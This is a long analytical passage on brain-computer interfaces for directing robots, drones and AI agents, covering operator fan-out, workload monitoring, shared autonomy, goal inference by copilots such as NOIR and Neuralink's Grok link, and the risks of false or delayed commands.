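Mondada and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL designed their system for an operator standing among robots that mostly work by themselves. When a robot meets a problem it can't solve, it stops and waits for a command. The operator selects it by looking at its blinking lights, which produce a visual evoked potential.

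In the main experiment, three small wheeled robots stood in a half circle around the participant, 90 degrees apart. Each blinked red at its own rate of 8, 10 or 12 times per second. The computer compared two seconds of EEG from the back of the participant's head with an ideal response to each blinking rate. It repeated the comparison with slightly longer stretches of signal until four comparisons in a row matched the same robot. That robot turned green, and the participant then commanded it with a handheld infrared remote control rather than by EEG. The other two robots did not respond to the remote.

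Ten people tried the system, seven of whom had never used EEG before. After four seconds, it picked the right robot 75% of the time on average. One participant reached 98% with the robot blinking at 8 times per second, while another reached only 34% with the one blinking at 12, which is about what guessing would give. The robot blinking at 12 was also the hardest to select on average, at 66%, which would be a problem if it needed the operator's help.

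Mondada and colleagues estimate that repeating one selection in five would add 20% to the selection time. At 75% accuracy, the operator would repeat one in four, and some repeats would fail too, so the average selection would take about 5.3 seconds. The operator also needs time to notice that the wrong robot has turned green. In later tests, users could restart a selection by shaking their heads, which a motion sensor in the headset detected.

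The head-direction sensor alone might have been enough to show which robot people meant, because the robots were 90 degrees apart and people would normally turn their heads to look at a different one. Placing two robots side by side would better test what EEG adds. Mondada and colleagues suggest using head direction to narrow the choice to part of the swarm and EEG to pick a robot from it. They wanted to spare operators from learning codes such as robot numbers or gestures, but someone already holding a remote control could probably learn to select a robot by pressing its number.

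There is a stronger case for using a brain signal when both hands are busy. *Combination of Augmented Reality Based Brain-Computer Interface and EyeTracking* (2024) describes a system for this situation. An augmented-reality headset displays a menu of commands for a group of robots. The user looks at the command they want, and the system detects a brain response that follows when the eyes settle on something. An eye tracker can show where someone is looking, but not whether they want to select what they are looking at. EEG could help make that distinction if the brain responds differently to the item a person is searching for.

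In an online test, the system recognised the right command 90.67% of the time. An operator could combine the two methods by selecting a robot with its blinking lights and then choosing its command from the menu. Both choices would be right about 68% of the time at these accuracies if errors were independent.

### Two operators for two drones

Brain signals can also provide more commands when more than one person gives them. In *A group brain-controlled method for UAVs using a hybrid paradigm* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people flew two small drones together. One person's commands set the direction of flight and the other's set the formation. Both made real hand movements, such as a grasp or a thumbs-up, and the decoder combined EEG with electrical signals from their muscles. They could also make the drones land or hover by looking at flickering patches on a screen.

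Across five pairs drawn from eight people, the system recognised 160 of 180 commands (89%). This rate depends on the mix of commands, because in earlier tests without the drones, accuracy averaged 79% for the six hand movements and 99% for the two flickering patches.

The study gives little evidence that one person could direct several robots. It used two operators for two drones, the usual ratio for remote control, and neither operator could send one drone off by itself. The menu included V-shaped and W-shaped formations, but two drones can only form a line. The system also relies on hand movements, and anyone who can make them could hold a controller instead.

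In *Brain-Machine Interfacing-Based Teleoperation of Multiple Coordinated Mobile Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2017), only one operator gave movement commands, using visual evoked potentials. However, the robots followed a leader in formation, so the operator was again commanding a group.

### DARPA's three simulated aircraft

In September 2018, Justin Sanchez, who directed DARPA's biological technology office, made the best-known claim that one person has controlled several aircraft by thought. He said that brain signals could command "not just one aircraft but three simultaneous types of aircraft", and that the aircraft could also send signals back to the user's brain. Defense One's *It’s Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* compared this to a telepathic conversation with several jets or drones.

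Tim Kilbride, a DARPA spokesperson, gave The Daily Beast a more modest account, in which one volunteer flew aircraft that existed only in a flight simulator. Nathan Copeland, a partially paralysed man with a brain implant, did the tests in Pittsburgh between June 2016 and January 2017. He steered a lead aircraft up, down and sideways through hoops in the middle of a screen. He also kept two support aircraft in formation by correcting their sideways course so that they passed through their own hoops, which appeared in shifting positions at the top of the screen.

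According to Kilbride, the signals to the brain belonged to a separate phase of the experiment, with a single drone, in which the user felt sensations that prompted them to steer it left or right. He does not describe one person flying three aircraft while receiving signals from them, although Sanchez's remarks give that impression. Sanchez also placed the experiment a "handful of months" before his announcement, but by Kilbride's dates it had ended about 20 months before the announcement. Sanchez may have had a later test in mind, or he may have combined several results.

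Copeland's task was still harder than steering a formation as one unit, because the support aircraft had their own hoops. It involved at most four degrees of freedom, two for the lead aircraft and one for each of the others. T5 later controlled four degrees of freedom with his virtual fingers, so the claim is plausible.

The two articles describe the task but don't report how many hoops the aircraft passed through, how often a correction meant for one aircraft moved another, or how much of the formation flying the simulator did by itself. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether Copeland was directing three aircraft or flying one and occasionally correcting the other two.

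### How many robots one person can look after

Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can keep usefully employed. A simple estimate is:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

The number of robots one operator can look after depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work before it needs the operator, and interaction time (IT), which is how long each intervention takes. While one robot works alone, the operator has time for NT/IT interventions with others, so the operator can look after NT/IT + 1 robots in total. If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and an intervention takes 5 seconds, the total is 60/5 + 1 = 13 robots. If an intervention takes 30 seconds, the total drops to 3.

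Measured values can be much lower. In a search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could make its own plans and 1.66 for one that couldn't. By the formula, participants spent about 43% of their time on the robot that could plan and 60% on the other. In practice, this means one person could look after two robots that can plan, but only one that can't. These figures come from how people divided their time between the robot and a set of puzzles, and a second robot might be harder to deal with than puzzles.

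The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch between robots. An operator returning to a robot has to remember what it was doing and work out where it is now. If this takes 5 seconds, a 5-second intervention takes 10, and the estimate falls from 13 robots to 7. With 30-second interventions, it falls only from 3 to 2.7. Switching therefore matters most when interventions are short, so switching time limits how much a faster link can help.

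Another problem is that robots may have to wait for help. The estimate of 13 assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the one before. If the robots need help at random moments, and the interventions vary in length around the same average, a standard queueing calculation gives an average of about ten robots working and two waiting at any moment. A robot that stops waits about 12 seconds before the operator starts to help it.

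Averages are least useful when several robots fail at once. A gust of wind or a lost radio connection can stop all 13 robots together, and if the operator spends 5 seconds on each, the last one waits a minute. This may not matter for a wheeled robot stuck at a door, but a drone could have crashed by then. It would be better to send all the drones a single command to land, even if the operator normally directs them one by one.

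*From One to Many* (2024) found that people reported more mental effort when they interacted with larger groups of active robots, particularly in the longest sessions. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) argue that there is no universal limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, because it varies with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour. Their results suggest that it may also depend on what the operator was doing just beforehand.

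In one experiment, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload. They tended to rate the task as more demanding when the number of drones had just fallen slightly than when it had stayed the same, and as equally or less demanding when it had just risen slightly. These differences in workload disappeared after larger changes, but people made more mistakes after an increase of eight drones. Software could easily report a missing drone, so the experiment measures how well people keep track of a group rather than how well they could control one. It still suggests that taking a few robots away from a struggling operator may bring less relief than expected.

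### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest field tests of one person directing many robots did not use a brain-computer interface. In DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, drones and ground robots searched mock towns at US military training sites for printed tags that represented explosives, hostile people and other targets. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's commanders during the final exercise, in November 2021, and concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

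The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the robots on a three-dimensional model of the town. According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024), Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. If the commander ordered a survey of a building, for example, software chose suitable robots nearby, and each one planned its own route. Commanders could also specify which robots to use, but this took longer.

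Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Adams and colleagues counted scores of 60 or more as overload. Overload occurred in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1%, and the longest unbroken stretch lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because the researchers divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a model to estimate the visual part of the workload, which is a serious gap because the job is largely visual.

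The longest overload came when very few robots were active. The radio network kept failing, the team was restarting the system with 30 virtual vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue commands that didn't go through. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range. As the fan-out formula suggests, it may be easier to manage a hundred robots that need no attention than a few that don't respond.

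Choosing individual robots also raised workload. On one shift, the software was assigning real and virtual drones to the same jobs, so the commander had to pick out only the virtual ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real ones. The commander reported feeling "red lined" when this kind of work went on without a break.

The formula shows why nobody could direct every robot in the swarm individually. If each intervention took 10 seconds, an operator with 100 robots would get back to each one only about every 17 minutes, and the drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes. OFFSET gives good evidence that one person can supervise about 100 robots by choosing plays, but very little evidence that one person could direct them individually.

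Even the first claim needs qualification, because the study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. Some of the robots were also virtual. On the day visitors came to watch, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and passed 100 only after the team added virtual ones.

One person can issue the commands for 100 robots, but keeping the robots running takes several people. The commanders had other people to change batteries, watch for safety problems, run the software that passed on the commands and advise on what to do next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the work among five roles, including a commander who set objectives and an operator who controlled the swarm.

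### What a brain link could speed up

Present EEG methods would reduce fan-out for an operator with working hands. Suppose the operator takes two seconds to notice that a robot needs help and three to check that a command has worked. Selecting the robot and giving the command by hand might take another second each, for a total of seven seconds. If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds, the operator can look after nine.

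With EEG, selecting the robot takes 5.3 seconds on average at the accuracy Mondada and colleagues measured. Choosing among four commands takes about 4.4 seconds if each attempt takes four seconds and is right 90% of the time. With five seconds for noticing and checking, the total rises to almost 15 seconds, and fan-out drops to five. A perfect link that made selection and command instantaneous would raise fan-out only to 13, because the operator would still need those five seconds. The five seconds is a guess, but any time spent noticing and checking limits fan-out. Doubling the time each robot can work alone would raise fan-out from nine to 18 without any brain link.

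An implant looks much better than EEG for directing robots individually. A paralysed operator with good cursor control could click on a robot and then on a command in about two seconds, and so look after as many robots as someone using a mouse. This wouldn't require a decoder designed for robots, but nobody appears to have tested it with several real robots.

Remote operators may need the most help with checking on their robots. Tyler, Adavikottu and colleagues (2025) note in *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems* that operators often rely on delayed or inconsistent video, which makes it harder to follow what is happening. A link that carried signals back to the brain might help, but in DARPA's experiment the signals only prompted the user to steer left or right, which a robot could also do with a beep in one ear.

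### Measuring workload from brain signals

A brain-computer interface could also help without carrying commands. In passive monitoring, the system estimates the operator's mental state while they work as usual. If it detects overload, it could hold back non-urgent requests, pass some robots to a colleague or let the robots do more by themselves. Unlike selecting a robot by EEG, this takes none of the operator's time.

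EEG is a reasonable candidate for the job. *Systematic Review of Experimental Paradigms and Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that many studies have found characteristic changes in EEG rhythms at different levels of workload, and that the equipment is cheap, portable and quick to register changes. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) describes an experiment that used a simple index:

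engagement = 20 × beta/(alpha + theta)

Beta, alpha and theta are three EEG rhythms. Beta is the fastest and tends to be stronger when people are alert, while alpha tends to be stronger when they relax. Participants had to keep a moving target under control, and the system used the index calculated from the rhythms' strengths to switch this task between manual and automatic. Participants performed better than control groups and reported lower workload.

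This is the most direct evidence that passive EEG monitoring can help an operator. But the study measured the benefit of switching and doesn't show how accurately the index detects overload. The participants also had only one tracking task, which is very different from supervising robots that fail in various ways.

The accuracy of workload estimates is hard to measure because researchers cannot know a person's true workload for certain. In the OFFSET exercise, the commander on the visitors' day rated their own workload below the algorithm's estimate in eight of 13 reports. The algorithm classified 16% of its estimates as overload while the visitors were watching, compared with about 5% afterwards. The commander had more to do at first, but also reported very high stress, which raises heart rate and breathing. Adams and colleagues conclude that stress probably inflated the physical part of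 the estimate. An EEG monitor trained on one kind of mental effort would face a similar problem if the operator became tired or frightened.

Even an accurate monitor would give many false alarms. Suppose it detected 90% of overloaded moments and wrongly reported overload in 10% of normal ones. If the operator was overloaded 3.1% of the time, as in OFFSET, only about 22% of its alarms would be correct. A system that took robots away at every alarm would usually interrupt an operator who was coping well. A safer system would wait for several alarms in a row and start with small changes, such as delaying a routine message.

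Detecting operator overload may not require brain signals. Adams and colleagues regard EEG as impractical for people working in changing, unstructured conditions, so they used a chest strap and a microphone. They cite an earlier experiment in which a system used these kinds of measurements to adjust its level of automation, and people supervising a simulated aircraft performed better overall. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (2023) describes a surveillance system with two operators and six robots that redistributes the work using wearable sensors, observed behaviour and the operators' own ratings. An EEG headset would be worth wearing only if it detected overload earlier or more reliably than a heart-rate monitor, and a fair test would have the same operators wear both.

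## Software that completes the operator's commands

An operator can manage more robots if each command does more. Suppose the operator wants a robotic arm to bring them a cup. With the least help, the operator steers the arm all the way and software only smooths the movement, much as it nudged T5's fingers back to neutral. With more help, the software infers which cup the operator is reaching for and guides the arm there. With the most help, the operator gives a short instruction such as "bring me some tea", and the software decides which cup to use, how to fill it and what to do if the kettle is empty.

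Each step up in automation lets the user do more with a poor signal, but it also leaves more decisions to the software. A user who gets the tea may not know how many decisions the software made.

### Sharing the steering

Smoothing usually means averaging the last few decoded velocities. This removes jitter, but the arm takes longer to respond when the user changes direction. If the software also has a guess about the goal, it can steer too, and a simple rule blends the two commands:

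*u* = (1 − *a*) u_user + *a* u_software

Here u_user is the velocity the decoder estimates from the brain signal, and u_software is the velocity that would move the hand towards the software's best guess. The number *a* ranges from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the software does.

Suppose the user wants the cup on the right, and the decoder correctly outputs 5 centimetres per second to the right. The software has predicted the cup on the left and outputs the same speed in that direction. With *a* at 0.25, the hand moves right at 2.5 centimetres per second. At 0.5 it stops, and at 0.75 it moves left.

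A higher *a* helps when the software has guessed correctly. A decoding error that would push the hand off course at 2 centimetres per second pushes it at only 1 when *a* is 0.5. But the rule shrinks all of the user's input by the same factor, including any attempt to correct the software. If the user relaxes, so that u_user is zero, and *a* is 0.5, the hand still moves at half the software's speed, so the user needs a separate way to stop it.

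Averaging can also turn two safe plans into a dangerous one. If the user steers left around a vase and the software steers right, an even blend heads straight for the vase. A designer can keep *a* low until the software has a high-confidence estimate of the goal, but this doesn't help if that estimate is wrong.

*Multiagent Copilot Approach for Shared Autonomy between Human EEG and TD3* (2023) distinguishes designs in which the human dominates, the machine dominates, or the two reach a consensus. It describes earlier work in which a learning algorithm helped with navigation and the user could only tell it to pass or stop. The user couldn't suggest a better move because the system relied on the error-related potential, a brain response that follows the perception of a mistake. The paper proposes letting the user give active commands alongside the software.

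### Guessing which cup the user wants

Suppose there are two cups, A and B. The user wants B, and the decoder, which is right 80% of the time for either cup, reports "B". The software also has a prior, its estimate of how likely the user is to want each cup before it takes the brain signal into account. The prior might come from which cup the user chose on other mornings, or which one the hand is closer to. Bayes' rule combines the two:

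belief in B = (0.8 × prior for B)/(0.8 × prior for B + 0.2 × prior for A)

If the prior for B is 30%, the belief rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, and the robot goes to cup B. If the prior is only 10%, the belief rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. The robot then goes to cup A, even though the user sent the right signal and the decoder read it correctly.

There is nothing wrong with the software's arithmetic. If the user really does want cup A nine times out of ten, a reading of "B" is more likely to be a decoding error than a genuine request for B. This is how 100 requests would turn out on average:

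| Cup the user wants | Requests | Right if the robot follows the decoder | Right if the robot follows the software's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 72 | 90 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 90 |

Following the software's estimate makes more deliveries correct, but the user never gets cup B, because with this prior no single decoder reading can change what the robot does. The robot would get the same 90 requests right with the headset switched off. With two options, this happens whenever the prior for one is lower than the decoder's error rate.

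The robot could ask the user to repeat the command. A second reading of "B" would raise the belief from 31% to 64% if the two readings' errors were independent, but a decoder that has drifted can make the same mistake twice. The robot could also show the user its choice and wait for approval before moving.

The software should also account for how much each mistake matters. If cup B holds the user's medicine, going to A by mistake could be much worse than going to B by mistake. If there is a 31% probability that the user wants B, the robot should go to B when missing B is more than 2.25 times as bad as missing A. Someone has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other, and the user has a better claim to do so than the manufacturer.

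Learning from experience can make the problem worse. If the software counts each trip to cup A as evidence that the user wanted that cup, every time it overrules a request for cup B, it becomes more likely to overrule the next one.

### UCLA's AI copilot

In 2025, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested goal inference with an EEG headset. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the four participants were three people without motor impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down. A decoder estimated how each participant wanted to move. A camera-based AI system, which the researchers call a copilot, then inferred the participant's goal and helped them reach it.

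The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces: Converging Frontiers in Neural Signal Decoding and Flexible Bioelectronics Integration* describes the decoder as a neural network that extracts features from the EEG, followed by a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next movement from the last one, then corrects the prediction using the new signal, giving more weight to whichever of the two is usually more reliable. The decoder also kept adapting while people used it.

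In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets on a screen and held it on each for at least half a second. With the copilot, the participants without impairments reached targets at 2.1 times their rate without it, and the paralysed participant at 3.9 times his. In the other task, participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to designated places on a table. The paralysed participant could not complete this task without the copilot, but with it he took about six and a half minutes and had a success rate of 93%.

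Testing people with the copilot on and off shows that it helps considerably, but not how much the participant still had to contribute. A camera can locate the blocks and the places they might go, so even a weak brain signal may be enough to choose between them. UCLA says the copilot did not use eye movements, which would have been an easy way to find the target. The paralysed man could presumably also use his hands, so it would be worth testing people who can't, who would have more use for a robotic arm.

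Kao hopes that AI can make EEG useful enough for people to avoid brain surgery. This seems realistic for tasks with a few visible objects and a predictable aim. A camera can supply the exact position of a cup, so the EEG signal doesn't have to carry it. But the camera can't show which of two similar cups the user prefers today. If the headset doesn't pick that up either, improving the copilot can only make its guess more accurate.

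### Choosing the object and the action

Stanford's Neural Signal Operated Intelligent Robots (NOIR) asks the user for a series of choices instead of continuous steering. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *NOIR*, divide each request into what object to use, how to use it and where:

- Software finds the objects in a camera image and makes each flicker at its own rate on a screen. The user looks at one for ten seconds.
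- The user chooses among up to four skills, such as picking up or pushing, by imagining moving the left hand, the right hand or the legs, or by resting.
- The user moves a cursor to the exact spot, again by imagining movements.

The user can tense the jaw to confirm or reject each choice, and the robot then carries out the skill by itself. Three healthy people used the system for 15 household tasks, including ironing and tic-tac-toe. One of them also did five more, such as making sukiyaki, a Japanese hotpot. Tasks took 1.83 attempts on average. Successful attempts averaged about 20 minutes, 80% of which was spent on the user's decisions and the decoding.

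The decoder found the right object 81% of the time but the right skill only 42% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that no task failed because of a decoding error. The computer detected the jaw signal with 100% accuracy, so users could reject wrong choices before the robot acted. The failures happened when users themselves chose the wrong skill or place.

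Much of the system's success comes from the jaw signal that users give to accept a skill. At 42% accuracy, a user would need about 2.4 tries to get the right skill, if each try were independent. If the computer ignored the brain signal and offered the four skills one at a time until the user accepted one, it would need 2.5 tries on average. Zhang and colleagues write that participants communicated using only brain signals, but the most reliable signal came from a muscle, and someone with advanced ALS might not be able to produce it.

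The users still did the planning, sometimes cleverly. The robot's picking skill couldn't lift a book lying flat on a table, so they had the robot push the book to the edge and grasp it from the side. They also used the pushing skill to cut a banana. Software that only proposed the usual skill for each object would probably not have suggested either approach.

### Adding a model that proposes the next step

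*NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images and text. The user does the task once, and GPT-4o receives pictures of each stage, labelled with the object and skill the user chose. When the user does the task again, GPT-4o compares new pictures with the old ones, finds the stage that matches best and proposes the object and skill that came next.

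In use, these proposals were right 83% of the time. At that rate, every proposal in a five-step task would be right only about 39% of the time, so the user still has to check them. The proposals are also based on what the user did last time, so someone who poured tea yesterday and wants juice today would have to notice the wrong proposal and reject it.

The paper reports that NOIR 2.0 cut the time to complete a task by 46%, but GPT-4o had little to do with this. Better decoding and a better way of moving the cursor had already reduced the average from 14.7 minutes to 8.3. Adding the learned predictions, including a second model that proposed where to act, reduced it only to 8.0:

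| Task | NOIR | NOIR 2.0 without predictions | NOIR 2.0 with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a spill | 14.7 minutes | 9.1 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Opening a basket | 15.9 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Pouring tea | 13.5 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 12.6 minutes |

Pouring tea took longer with the predictions than without them. All the new results come from one healthy participant, while the original NOIR times are averages for three people, so some of the improvement may come from differences between participants. The better decoder is a clearer advance. It identified the right skill 61% of the time, which would reduce the average number of tries to about 1.6, compared with 2.5 when going through the menu.

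NOIR 2.0 also shows how this kind of help could let one person use several robots. The fan-out formula amounts to dividing a task's total time by the time the operator spends on it. For these three tasks, that gives 1.2 robots with the original NOIR and 1.9 with NOIR 2.0 and its predictions. Kim and colleagues used only one arm, and a user with two would also need time to switch between them. But cutting the operator's share of the task time from over 80% to about half could make a second robot worthwhile.

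Meunier, Žák and colleagues (2024), in *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface*, propose leaving even more to the software. The user provides a high-level intention, and a pre-trained AI agent works out the details. They illustrate the idea with an EEG system for conversation. They hope the approach will help people with cognitive impairments, who often can't use conventional BCIs because these require intact cognitive abilities. These users might benefit most from software that fills in what they can't express, but they may also find it hardest to notice when it gets something wrong.

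### Handing the computer to Grok

In late October 2026, Neuralink showed a prototype that connects its implant to Grok, an AI agent from Musk's company xAI. According to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*, a report on iXBT, the user imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. Grok then takes control of the computer's operating system and carries it out. Engineers tested the prototype during a 72-hour session at a participant's home.

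*马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网), identifies the participant as Kenneth, who had been diagnosed with ALS seven years earlier. In the demonstration, Grok took control of the screen and opened YouTube. Kenneth chose to call the agent and chose what to ask for, the decoding software inferred his words, and Grok selected the actions on the screen. A separate new feature detects when a user is trying to speak, so users no longer have to press a button to start and stop recording.

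According to the article, moving a cursor by thought can take dozens or hundreds of steps, and the user has to watch throughout. An agent turns one sentence into a series of actions without any more electrodes. By Zheng and Meister's method of counting one bit per character, "open YouTube" carries about 12 bits, and a request that took Grok an hour to complete might carry only a few times more. Needing fewer commands is an advantage for someone who finds each one tiring. However, opening YouTube takes only a few clicks, so the demonstration is a poor test of how well the arrangement would handle a long task.

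*Управление iPhone силой мысли*, from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина, notes that Neuralink gave no precise decoding accuracy with the demonstration. Even at the 5.8% word error rate described earlier, many instructions would contain a wrong word. A user can usually undo a wrong cursor click with one more click, but an agent may take many actions based on a wrong word before the user notices.

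Grok could probably work out what the user meant in many of these cases from the rest of the sentence. But it would do so the way the robot chose between cups, by favouring the more usual request. If the user asks for a curry without peanuts and the decoder produces "with peanuts", nothing in the sentence would look wrong, because plenty of people order curry with peanuts. Neuralink's Bloom app lets users correct misread text. It would be sensible to use this feature to show users the decoded instruction before Grok acts on it, at least for orders and payments.

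Even a perfectly decoded instruction leaves a lot out. "Order my usual dinner" includes no spending limit and no plan for what to do if the restaurant is closed. A person helping would probably ask, or know from experience. A software agent could open an account with another restaurant and save the user's bank card there without contradicting the instruction. People who communicate easily can add limits as they think of them, but a user for whom every sentence is an effort will add fewer. It therefore makes sense to set limits in advance, for example by listing the apps the agent may use and requiring approval for anything it can't undo.

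The same gap would matter more with robots. If a user told three of them to clear the hallway, they might remove the boxes along with a walking frame that a visitor had left by the door. Because one sentence would direct all three, a single misunderstanding could cause them all to make mistakes at once. The user would then have to notice the mistake and describe it while the robots were still working.

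An earlier Neuralink user, Brad Smith, who cannot speak, had already let Grok complete what he wanted to express. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* describes a post on X in which Smith said he was "typing this straight from my brain", though its punctuation made readers suspect a chatbot. Smith told *MIT Technology Review* that he had asked Grok to turn text he had provided into full answers. There is nothing wrong with this kind of help, and a fluent reply may be very valuable to someone who types slowly. But readers can't tell which words are Smith's, which matters in a text about how it feels to use the implant.

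### Measuring how much the software does

In the two-cup example, the robot delivered the right cup 90% of the time without using the brain signal. The standard formula for two options at 90% accuracy gives 0.53 bits per selection, but the user conveyed zero bits, because the robot went to cup A whatever the user did. The formula is meant for equally likely options, whereas a system with a strong prior performs well because one option is much more likely than the other.

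The UCLA experiment showed what the software adds by turning it off. To find out what the user adds, researchers could leave the software on and replace the user's signal with one recorded during a different trial. If the arm still delivered most of the blocks, the software would account for most of the system's success. For NOIR, they could keep the jaw signal and replace only the EEG, to test whether the brain signal makes the system any faster than going through the menu.

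This test could underestimate what the user can do, because someone who knows that the copilot will finish the reach may stop concentrating halfway. A user with a low share when the software is on might be able to do more if they had to.

Researchers could also tell participants to pursue goals that the software rates as unlikely, and report those results separately. In the cup example, the success rate would be 100% when the user wanted A and zero when they wanted B, a difference hidden by the overall score of 90%. Each time the decoder's output differed from the software's, researchers could also record which one the robot followed and what the user had wanted. With an agent such as Grok, they could similarly compare what the user meant to ask for with the decoded text, and then with everything the agent did.

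For someone deciding whether to rely on one of these systems, the success rate on unusual requests is probably more useful than the software's percentage share of the steering. A user who wants tea may not care whether they or the software did most of the steering, but they are much more likely to care whether the robot will bring something different when they ask for it.

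## Unintended commands, and how the robots are stopped

Besides carrying out a request wrongly, robots can move when the user hasn't asked for anything. Suppose three robots are waiting by a doorway while their user talks to a visitor. If the decoder mistakes unrelated brain activity for "forward", all three start moving.

That is one of four faults that can make brain-controlled robots do something the user doesn't want:

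| Fault | What one robot does | What a group does |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder issues a command when the user intends none | Sets off unexpectedly | All the robots set off at once |
| The decoder misreads an intended command | Turns left instead of right | All turn left, and may meet the same obstacle |
| A correct command arrives late | Stops beyond the doorway | Robots that receive it at different moments may run into each other |
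| The link drops | Stops or repeats its last command, depending on its programming | Some robots may lose contact while the others carry on |

The last column covers the case where every command goes to the whole group. If the user directs the robots individually, a decoding error can also send the intended command to the wrong robot.

### Commands the user never gave

In the idle state, the user intends no command and the decoder should issue none. *Self-Paced (Asynchronous) BCI Control of a Wheelchair in Virtual Environments* says the user may be daydreaming, thinking about something else or performing some other action. Many laboratory systems avoid having to detect this state by accepting commands only in fixed time slots. *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection* points out that such a system produces random output if its user takes a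 break to think. Suresh and Schwager's two-state decoder had a similar limitation.

Even a very low error rate can produce several false commands an hour. A decoder that checks for a command once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour. If it errs in 0.1% of idle seconds, it issues an average of 3.6 false commands per hour of idle time. If each command is broadcast to ten robots, that makes 36 unintended robot actions. The user still has only 3.6 false commands to correct, because one "stop" can reach every robot, but ten moving robots have many more chances to hit something than one does.

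Measured rates of false commands have been higher. *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface* (Bashashati, Ward and Birch, 2007) reports that an EEG switch detected 41% of intended commands when its false positive rate was fixed at 1%. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces: Converging Frontiers* describes a more recent system for a robotic arm, which combined flickering options with eye signals and had a false positive rate of 1.25% in a spelling test. The number of false commands an hour depends on how often the decoder makes a decision. At 1.25%, a decoder would produce 45 false commands an hour if it made one decision a second, and about 11 if it made one every four seconds.

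These errors are hard to measure in daily life because researchers can't observe what the user intended. They can tell the user when to give a command, or ask the user to report each mistake. But someone told to sit still and rest in a laboratory may produce fewer false commands than someone chatting over lunch. The same review recommends measuring the cumulative risk over several hours or days, which would be more useful to a prospective user than another short test.

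### Late commands and lost links

Even a correctly decoded command takes time to reach the robot's motors. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control*, measured a delay of 0.21 seconds between a computer's signal and a robotic arm's movement. Recording enough brain activity to decode a command usually takes longer. If recording adds 0.8 seconds, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels about 50 centimetres before it begins to respond. With the five seconds of motor imagery that Canal and colleagues used for each input, it would travel more than 2.5 metres.

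Differences in stopping delay matter more for a group because the robots can hit each other. Suppose several robots drive in a line at one metre per second, 30 centimetres apart. If the front robot stops half a second before the second, the second will hit it. Robots that sense their neighbours and keep their own distance could avoid this, but robots that rely on a central computer for spacing might not.

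A delay can also lead the user to give too many commands. If the robots don't turn when expected, the user may repeat "left", and the robots then turn twice.

When the link drops altogether, a robot that keeps following its last velocity command could travel five metres in ten seconds. The usual defence is a timeout. For example, the computer might send a message every tenth of a second, and each robot would stop if it received nothing for three-tenths of a second. A shorter timeout reduces how far a robot can travel out of contact, but causes more unnecessary stops when the radio signal fades briefly.

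The timeout on the robots won't detect a headset that has slipped off, because the computer can keep sending messages on time while the decoder turns electrical noise into commands. The computer also has to check the brain recording, for example by looking for electrodes that have lost contact, and tell the robots to stop if the recording is unusable.

Stopping isn't always safe. A wheeled robot can usually stand still, but a drone has to hover or land, and a humanoid halfway through a step has to finish it. An arm holding a cup should keep its grip, while an arm pressing against someone should move away. Robots that stop in a doorway may trap others in the group behind them. The designer therefore has to choose a safe response for each kind of robot and situation before the link fails.

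### What the safeguards cost

A decoder can wait until it has detected the same command several times in a row. In the example above, requiring two consecutive seconds would reduce false commands from 3.6 an hour to about one in 12 days of continuous use, if errors were independent from one second to the next. They often won't be, because a loose electrode or a distracting thought can last two seconds. Waiting also adds a second to every command and makes the decoder miss more of them. If it had a 90% chance of recognising an intended command in each second, it would have only an 81% chance of recognising it twice in a row.

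If the user has to confirm each command with a second selection, and each selection takes four seconds, giving a command takes eight. That delay is acceptable for sending robots to another room but far too long for steering them around a visitor. A stop command shouldn't need confirmation.

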